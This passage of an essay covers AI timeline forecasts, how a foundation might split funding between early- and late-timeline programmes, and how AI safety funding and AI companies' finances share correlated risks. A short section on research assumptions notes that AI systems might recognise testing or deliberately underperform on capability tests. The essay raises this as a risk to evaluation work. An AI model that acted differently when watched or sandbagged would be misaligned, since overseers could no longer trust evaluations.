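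Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 is already out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Kokotajlo, put the chance of AI that matches top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Later that month, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects slower progress. Both were asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

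| Forecast | Median date | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2030 | about 50% or a little more |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | before 2029 | well over 50% |
| Ord, 2026 | 2038 | about 20% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 2040, for full automation | somewhat over 20% |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | well under 25% |

### Opposite sides of the threshold

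Programme A has the higher expected value when the probability of an early transformation is above 0.375. A risk-neutral foundation that trusted Kokotajlo's forecast would therefore put all its money into A, and one that trusted Ord's would put it all into B.

Their definitions might explain some of this. AI could match top experts a couple of years before it doubles the rate of progress, because laboratories and factories take time to change. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave a 28% chance of expert-level AI by January 2029. If the transformation came two years later, that forecast would imply a 28% chance of it by the end of 2030, and he and Ord would both favour B. His newer forecast gives expert-level AI a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so he would favour A even with the same two-year delay.

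Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the same event, so their disagreement isn't due to different definitions. Patel says the two agreed that 20% and 50% aren't hugely different, because the world needs a plan either way. But where the foundation's whole $100 million goes depends on which of the two probabilities it accepts.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a foundation has to estimate the chance of a slowdown itself. If it thought an early transformation was 60% likely without a slowdown, and that a slowdown lasting past 2030 was 50% likely, its overall probability of an early transformation would be 30% and it should choose B.

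The credible range of 0.2 to 0.6 now looks too narrow, because the expert panel's chance is probably below 0.2 and Kokotajlo's may well be above 0.6. Widening the range wouldn't affect the maxmin split, but it would leave more room for disagreement at a foundation that averages the forecasts.

### Most forecasts were too slow

Forecasts have moved much closer to the present. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

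A shift towards earlier dates doesn't mean that forecasters agree more. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, which brought them closer together. Kokotajlo's has since moved earlier again. The wording of the question can also shift forecasts by decades. The researchers who gave 2047 in 2023 gave 2116 when the survey asked about full automation of labour.

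Sarma and colleagues also mention that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The 2023 survey and the 2026 panel fit this pattern, with both medians 24 years away for roughly similar milestones.

No one can score a forecast of transformative AI until the date passes, but many forecasts of smaller steps have now come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. These are some of the clearest cases:

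| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic at about $65 billion |
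| Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October |

Todd found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It is too early to judge one of the leaders' boldest forecasts. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027.

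*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate for such an aggressive scenario. The team's own August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also lists misses. For example, the scenario expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened.

Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a good reason for the foundation to move somewhat towards earlier dates and to give more weight to people who expected fast progress. It doesn't justify raising the foundation's probability by a lot. Most forecasters, Todd included, also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The foundation's programmes depend on when AI transforms the world, which is closer to that question than to a mathematics score, and the record doesn't show how long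 it will take to get from capable AI to a changed world.

### METR's measurements

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produces the most closely watched measure of AI progress. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

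METR's estimated trend in AI time horizons is more robust than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

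It is also unclear how far the measure applies to ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours for the leading model in September, while OpenAI's figure implies about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks inside the companies may be impossible for anyone, which would explain part of this 133-fold gap but leave much of it unexplained.

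METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had more influence on forecasts. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest reason for their new forecast. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a result that had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model in August. With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation would give only about 1.2 times.

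Outsiders can't check which figure is more accurate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. A foundation that moves its money because of this report is relying on METR's judgement of evidence the foundation can't see.

### The optimiser's curse

An organisation that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose a foundation compares ten programmes that are each worth 50 units, using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 65, so the foundation expects about 65 units from the programme it funds and gets 50. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. The overestimate grows with the number of options,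 averaging about 6 units with two such programmes and 25 with a hundred.

The remedy is to *shrink* each estimate towards the average for similar programmes, and to shrink unreliable estimates more:

corrected value = average + *w* × (estimate − average).

The weight *w* is *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance of the programmes' true values and *E* is the variance of the error in the estimate. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose similar programmes are worth 50 units on average, with a standard deviation of 15.

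| Programme | Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well studied | 70 | 5 | 0.9 | 68 |
| Speculative | 90 | 30 | 0.2 | 58 |

The speculative programme looked better by 20 units and is now worse by 10. Organisations that work on AI are often in this position, because their most exciting ideas usually have the least evidence.

If every estimate is equally reliable, shrinking them towards their average leaves their order unchanged. A risk-neutral foundation with proportional payoffs should still put everything into the top programme, though it should expect less from it. But shrinking also narrows the gaps between estimates, which strengthens the case for splitting when returns diminish. Suppose two programmes have estimates of 100 and 60. Without shrinking, the next dollar should go to the second programme only once the first one's productivity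 has fallen by 40%. Shrinking both estimates halfway towards an average of 50 gives 75 and 55, so a fall of 27% is enough.

Programmes A and B are close enough that shrinking the estimates could change which one looks better. At a probability of 0.4, A leads by 40 expected units to 36, so B is better if A's full payoff is below 90 units instead of 100. Shrinking requires an average for similar programmes, but nobody has a collection of finished programmes for preparing the world for transformative AI. The foundation could use results from past grants in related fields, but it would also have to judge which ones count as similar.

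### Choosing without a probability

Some people respond by refusing to give a probability. Bayesians, who hold that rational people should assign a probability to everything they are unsure of, reply that the foundation will act as if it had one anyway. If it puts everything into Programme B because timelines are too uncertain to estimate, it makes the same choice as someone confident that the probability is below 0.375.

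With diminishing returns, a budget split can imply a quite exact probability. On the square-root curve, a risk-neutral foundation that splits its money evenly is acting as if the probability were 0.375, and one that gives A a quarter of the money is acting as if it were about 0.26. Board members can use this to test whether their budget matches their beliefs. They may find that they have voted every year for a split that implies a probability they would never state, perhaps because it was similar to the previous year's.

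Some Bayesians reply that a foundation that declines to forecast still implies a probability by how it splits its money. But the foundation might have chosen that split for other reasons, such as ambiguity aversion, and Ellsberg's urns show that a person's choices may not all fit a single probability. Even when a split does imply a probability, that probability may be wrong. The reply is still a good reason to doubt that declining to forecast is the cautious option. A foundation that distrusts forecasts still has to ask whether its present plan would make sense under the estimates it finds most believable.

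### Lead times and the pace of change

A data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, and Ord allows about five years for a book to have real influence. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, from 27 hours to 2,700, or well over a year of full-time work. In five years it would grow about 100,000-fold. That last figure isn't reliable as a forecast, so someone starting a book now can't use the trend to guess what AI will be like when people read it.

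Forecasts also change faster than such projects can. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI could replace a leading company's human researchers before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all thought this would probably happen in 2027.

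If a company had ordered a smaller data centre in late 2025 because these forecasters were becoming more cautious, it would probably still have been waiting for it when they reversed their view. The latest revision should therefore count for little by itself when a project takes years. The organisation needs a forecast for the project's whole useful life, with an estimate of how wrong it might be.

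Ord's experience shows the risk of giving up on slow projects too easily. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. There turned out to be time, and he meets people working on the largest risks who say the book inspired them.

### Will the uncertainty clear?

If a forecast could settle which of the foundation's two equally trusted camps is right, the one that says 0.2 or the one that says 0.6, the foundation would expect 54 units instead of 40. That gain is worth as much as having another $35 million to spend on Programme A.

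Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left. Sarma and colleagues say it may not resolve before governments have to make important decisions. The autumn of 2026 supports this more cautious claim, because a great deal of evidence arrived and people read it very differently. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier, Erdil stayed at 20%, and Naam argued that the main charts were misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

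However, some of the uncertainty will clear simply because time passes. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gave a 28% chance by January 2029 and about 50% by the end of 2030. If nothing has happened by January 2029, the chance for the remaining two years is (0.50 − 0.28)/0.72, or about 31%. Someone who held that forecast would then prefer Programme B, as Ord does already, and the dispute over the foundation's choice would have ended even though nobody would know the date.

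A foundation that waits for agreement on when AI will come is likely to get it in time only if AI comes late. If AI comes in 2028, the sceptics may remain unconvinced until shortly before, when it would be too late for Programme A to work. This is another way waiting favours Programme B.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should trigger a review of the plan. One example is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. On METR's trend, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027. But Naam's figures suggest that AI could pass this test on METR's tasks and still fail at most projects of that length inside a company. The foundation should therefore write down which tasks count and how often the AI must succeed, or its staff will argue about whether the trigger has been met instead of acting on it.

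### What it cost one organisation to change course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, worked for many years mainly on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe. In 2017 it began and hired for a new line of research, which it announced in late 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 it published a new strategy of putting communications and policy ahead of research and arguing for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Its leaders had come to think that research was very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and they saw that politicians and the public had started to take the danger seriously after ChatGPT appeared.

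Most obviously, MIRI lost time, taking about three years to get from giving up on its main plan to announcing another while AI advanced very quickly. It also lost expertise. A talent for mathematical logic is little help in briefing officials, so MIRI had to recruit writers and policy researchers, and in 2024 it parted ways with the team that had continued its older theoretical work. The field as a whole lost work that Krakovna had valued, although some of the researchers carried on elsewhere.

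MIRI kept other assets when it changed strategy. It had enough money to go without a public fundraiser from 2019 until late 2025, and its leaders were already well known. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, 20 months after MIRI announced the new strategy. That is much less than the five years Ord allows for a book, though his figure includes the time it needs to have an effect after publication.

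MIRI changed course largely because of what it learned about its own research and about politics, without needing agreement on when transformative AI would arrive. Other organisations may also find that results from their own work come sooner than better forecasts and are more useful for deciding whether to continue.

Switching costs mean that an organisation should ignore small changes in the forecast. Suppose the foundation has committed its money to one programme, and moving it to the other would lose 30% of what it could have achieved there. The foundation should then leave A for B only if the probability of an early transformation falls below about 0.30, and leave B for A only if it rises above about 0.46. A fall from 0.4 to 0.35, which would justify moving the whole $100 million if switching were free, no longer justifies moving any of it. Ord's 0.2 is below this range and Kokotajlo's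 latest forecast is above it, so a foundation that came to trust either of them might still have to switch despite the loss.

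## How far organisations' bets fail together

An organisation that can't tell which forecast is right can protect itself by backing projects that would fail for different reasons. The third factual dispute is whether AI organisations' bets differ in this way. Two charities with opposite plans may rely on the same donor, and two rival companies on the same lender. There is much better evidence about shared funding than about shared ideas.

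### Who pays for AI safety work

Manifund's bulletin lists figures for 13 funders of AI safety work, totalling about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
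| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven others | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

The three largest funders gave 89% of the total in 2025 and expect to give 78% in 2026. These figures are rough because many are guesses, some money is counted twice where one funder gave it to another, and the list leaves out most companies and governments. The list's $409 million for Coefficient also includes a fund that isn't only for AI. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, Coefficient's share for 2025 would be 69%.

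Economists often measure concentration by the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. This number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, but the 13 funders are still about as concentrated as three equal-sized ones.

Some of the 13 also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz is funding nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer grant-making platform. Coefficient's expected $1 billion comes from Good Ventures, his foundation with Cari Tuna. Together, these sources make up about 56% of the 2026 total.

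Funders with separate money may still rely on the same people's judgement. Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom have billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. If an adviser misjudges a project, every funder who relies on that adviser may turn it down.

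Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing for concentration by asking whether anyone else could take over most of a charity's budget if its main funder left. He thinks the answer is no for many of Coefficient's grantees. He has also sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars advises large donors for a living, which he admits gives him an interest in the answer.

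### Giving that depends on AI shares

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna, besides their Meta and Asana shares, had an early stake in Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Good Ventures and the OpenAI Foundation account for about two thirds of the expected giving in 2026, and both depend heavily on technology shares. If those shares halved and the two funders cut their grants in proportion, the field would lose about a third of its budget. The cut would probably be slower, since a large foundation can keep giving for years from what remains, and Moskovitz may have diversified by now.

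The money that people at Anthropic have promised is far larger, and nearly all of it is in Anthropic shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion, at about $95 a share, for the company's Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts. The same commitments were worth about $136 billion at the November offer price of $83. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) gives a price of $112.71 for the morning of 2 December, at which they would be worth about $185 billion. The $49 billion difference is 26 times what the 13 funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

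Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued this pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at nearly $80 billion by October. At the offer price, it was worth $112 billion. The company's share prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

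Nobody knows how much of the money from Anthropic shares will go to AI safety, since donors may prefer malaria nets or animal welfare. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027. Until then, a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce what they can give, so a charity that expands now in the hope of these gifts is betting on that price.

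Coefficient has weakened one such link. When it invests in AI companies as part of its grant-making, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so some malaria spending will then depend on the value of AI companies instead.

### When a funder should want AI shares

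A funder who thinks fast AI progress is the most dangerous case may have good reason to hold AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, and the funder will have more to spend. This is an example of *mission hedging*, which means investing in assets that do well when the funder's money is most needed.

Suppose the foundation with $100 million invests the money until it knows whether the transformation is early or late, and then funds the right programme. Suppose also that AI shares double if the transformation is early and lose two thirds of their value if it is late. If the probability of an early transformation is 0.4, the shares are worth $100 million on average, the same as cash.

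| Holding | Money if early | Money if late | Expected benefit, 100 early and 60 late | Expected benefit, 60 early and 100 late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100 million | $100 million | 76 | 84 |
| AI shares | $200 million | $33 million | 92 | 68 |

With the usual payoffs, a dollar does more good in the early world, so the shares add 16 units, but they subtract 16 if the payoffs are swapped. Whether mission hedging helps therefore depends on which future makes effort most valuable, the question disputed earlier.

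Diminishing returns reduce the gain from holding AI shares. On the square-root curve with the usual payoffs, it is best to hold about 62% in AI shares, which yields 78.5 units, compared with 76 from cash. A single funder should also count what other funders own. If the field already holds more than that proportion of its wealth in AI companies, a new donor can best hedge the field by owning something else.

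The hedge also works only if the donor can sell the shares in time. If AI transforms the world while they are still locked up, their high price won't pay for anything useful. Fast progress might also fail to raise share prices, for instance if competition passes most of the gains on to customers or a government takes control of the leading companies. Volatility also slows growth, as the Kelly rule implies. If two portfolios have the same average annual return, one whose value varies by 30% a year will typically grow about 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than one that varies by 15%.

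A funder who also plans for a slowdown has the most to lose. If governments agreed to limit AI development, shares in AI companies would probably fall. Charities would have more time and a real chance to help build the inspections such an agreement needs. Their money might also achieve more, because safety organisations could hire engineers laid off by AI companies. But their donors would be poorer, and anyone who held AI shares as a hedge against fast progress would have less to give just as these opportunities arose.

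### What rival companies have in common

Most leading AI companies rely on training larger models with more computing power. If that stopped producing better systems, they would all have too much capacity at once. They buy different chips, but many of those chips come from the same manufacturer. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Google and Nvidia, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for both. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore hurt a company with three chip suppliers almost as much as a company with one.

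The financing is less visible. Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, has promised to protect the lenders of $30 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying:

1. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold.
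2. The proceeds would go to the protected lenders first.
3. Broadcom would cover what those lenders were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Selling the equipment works well if only Anthropic is in trouble, because other AI companies would want it. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, there would be few buyers. With the full $30 billion outstanding, Broadcom would owe $10 billion if the equipment sold for $20 billion, and $25 billion if it sold for $5 billion.

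Broadcom would also be losing money in other ways at the same time. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November and would also lose equipment sales. Finance specialists call this *wrong-way risk*, meaning that a guarantee is most likely to be needed when the guarantor is weakest. Google has a similar problem because it supports the rent on five data centres built for Anthropic with $15.2 billion of debt, and it put about $10 billion more into Anthropic's shares at the flotation. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's other backers.

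Anthropic also shares lenders with its main rival, OpenAI. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 for companies including these two. If one defaulted, the lenders could charge the other more or refuse to lend to it.

Hutcheson is optimistic about financing partly because larger companies share the risk. That seems reasonable for a setback at one laboratory, since Broadcom and Google have other businesses and could absorb the loss. But the guarantees make a single failure less damaging by spreading the loss among companies that all need demand for AI to keep growing. Wagner's banks similarly became safer individually but more likely to fail together. Lenders do see some danger. Those without Broadcom's protection receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt, though part of the gap is because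 they are repaid last.

### The share falls of late 2026

The sell-off in autumn 2026 was a partial test of whether AI bets fail together. From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). On the morning of 20 November, chip makers, cloud companies and Caterpillar, which supplies power equipment to data centres, were all falling. Meta and Microsoft, which had been refuges in earlier scares, fell too (Morningstar, *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*, 2026). Spreading money across the AI supply chain would have given an investor little protection.

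Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November, moved with other AI stocks only some of the time. It fell 8.5% on 20 November, when Nvidia fell 14%, and both fell sharply again on the 24th, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). But on the 23rd it fell 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose about 6%. On the 25th it rose while companies that build AI infrastructure fell, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*. On the morning of 2 December it was up and Nvidia was down. On 4 December, Nvidia fell more than 7% while Anthropic rose 4.1% to a record, according to 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026), an AI-generated article.

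One reading is that investors expect companies that sell AI to do well even if their suppliers have been overvalued. Cheaper chips would help Anthropic, for example. If this reading is right, a donor with Anthropic shares and a donor with Nvidia shares are less exposed to the same shock than they seem.

A few weeks of prices can't establish that. Anthropic's shares had only ten daily price changes between their first close and 4 December. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.5 with Nvidia's changes would mean the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.86. Newly listed shares also behave oddly, because most holders can't sell yet. Part of Nvidia's fall was specific to the company, because it was without its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for part of November. The Nasdaq jumped on the 23rd, after his return.

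Share prices also don't measure what most AI organisations need to know. They reflect interest rates and investors' mood as well as expected profits, and the fall in the S&P 500 suggests that some of the joint movement came from a general loss of confidence. A company may still be able to pay its bills after its shares fall 40%, while a modest fall could bankrupt one that has to borrow that month. The relevant test for Anthropic and its lenders is a year of disappointing revenue across the industry, which hasn't happened yet.

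### Do research projects share assumptions?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety projects rest on the same assumptions. The closest evidence is about which work funders supported. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Coefficient made in 2024. About 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave.

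Many tests of behaviour assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If AI systems can tell when someone is testing them, many projects that rely on these tests lose value at once, however different their questions are. A fund that the training-data company Mercor started in September lists this problem among the research topics it wants to support. Tests of what a system can do are less vulnerable, but a system could deliberately do badly on those too.

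The 2024 figure is also out of date. Coefficient has since made its large grants to Redwood Research and Resolution, which work on control and alignment. It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These projects share a funder but seem to depend on quite different things going right.

When one funder has most of the money, its doubts about an approach can nearly end work on it. In 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* named areas that Coefficient supported only partly or not at all, including most work on agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason) and many think tanks outside the United States. Coefficient may have been right about all of them, but few other funders were large enough to act on a different view.

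An independent funder can help when another is slow to respond. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that more capable AI made technical safety research more worthwhile. AISTOF was already funding some of that research, so the field didn't have to wait for Coefficient. This is a single example, but Coefficient had little reason to admit the delay unless it was true.

New money from Anthropic's staff might not add much independence. Transformer warns of groupthink, because many people at the organisations that monitor AI companies already share a worldview with Anthropic's employees. These donors may also avoid groups such as PauseAI that want to stop the work that made them rich. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, which protects its independence but doesn't stop its staff from sharing the companies' assumptions. The article discloses that Transformer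 itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

### When agreement is a good sign

Funders may agree because the evidence is good. The head of AI grant-making at Coefficient Giving attributes their shorter timelines to rapid progress in AI, their own daily use of it, the rise of coding agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. If that evidence does point to an early transformation, sensible funders should reach the same conclusion, and a field that spent half its money on work suited to late timelines just for variety would waste some of it.

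Agreement among forecasters is less reassuring when they could all be making the same mistake. If ten forecasters each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is about 9 points, barely better than one forecaster's. Any mistake in METR's November report on Anthropic would affect all the forecasters who changed their predicted dates because of it. Their agreement would be more reassuring if they had reached it from different evidence, or before reading one another's work.

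Some duplication is useful. If a safety test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time, and a second, independent test has the same miss rate, both will miss it 9% of the time. A second team that reuses the first team's questions adds much less. A charity with two funders can survive if either of them leaves, though the overlap may look wasteful.

Having more independent funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking the project is a good idea, the chance that it gets money is 5% with one funder and about 40% with ten who judge separately, because a single mistake is enough. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Lewars replies that he wants a handful of large funders who compare notes, not a hundred who don't. Comparing notes makes their judgements less independent, but funders could discuss only possible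 harms and otherwise choose separately.

### What organisations could publish

Some organisations already publish part of what is needed. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, so readers can judge how far Epoch depends on one source. Manifund's *Trace* collects grant records from across the field, and covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November. Manifund has to guess where funders don't report, and for AISTOF it can itemise only 9% of the estimated total. Grant records also don't show what would happen to the donors' wealth in a crash.

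Funders could show how much their budgets depend on AI share prices without revealing their investments. Each could state how much it would expect to give next year if AI shares halved, and how much if they doubled. Adding up the answers would give the field's expected budget in each case, and charities could see whether their main funders would all cut back at once. Funders could also name the advisers they relied on for each large grant, which would show where apparently separate decisions came from one person's judgement.

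AI companies could publish what they must pay each year even if revenue falls, who has guaranteed those payments, and how much of their revenue comes from their own shareholders and suppliers. Anthropic had to disclose much of this when it listed its shares. The figures would be more useful if its rivals published them in the same form, because the largest danger is that several companies will need the same guarantor to pay in the same month.

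Each research project could name the few assumptions whose failure would make its results useless, and give a rough probability for each. Krakovna's 2017 list would be a starting point. Researchers might describe the same assumption in different words, and some would be reluctant to tell a funder what could make their project fail, so someone outside the funder should probably collect the answers and publish only totals. Even a crude count could show whether a tenth or two thirds of the field's money depends on AI systems behaving the same way in tests as in use.
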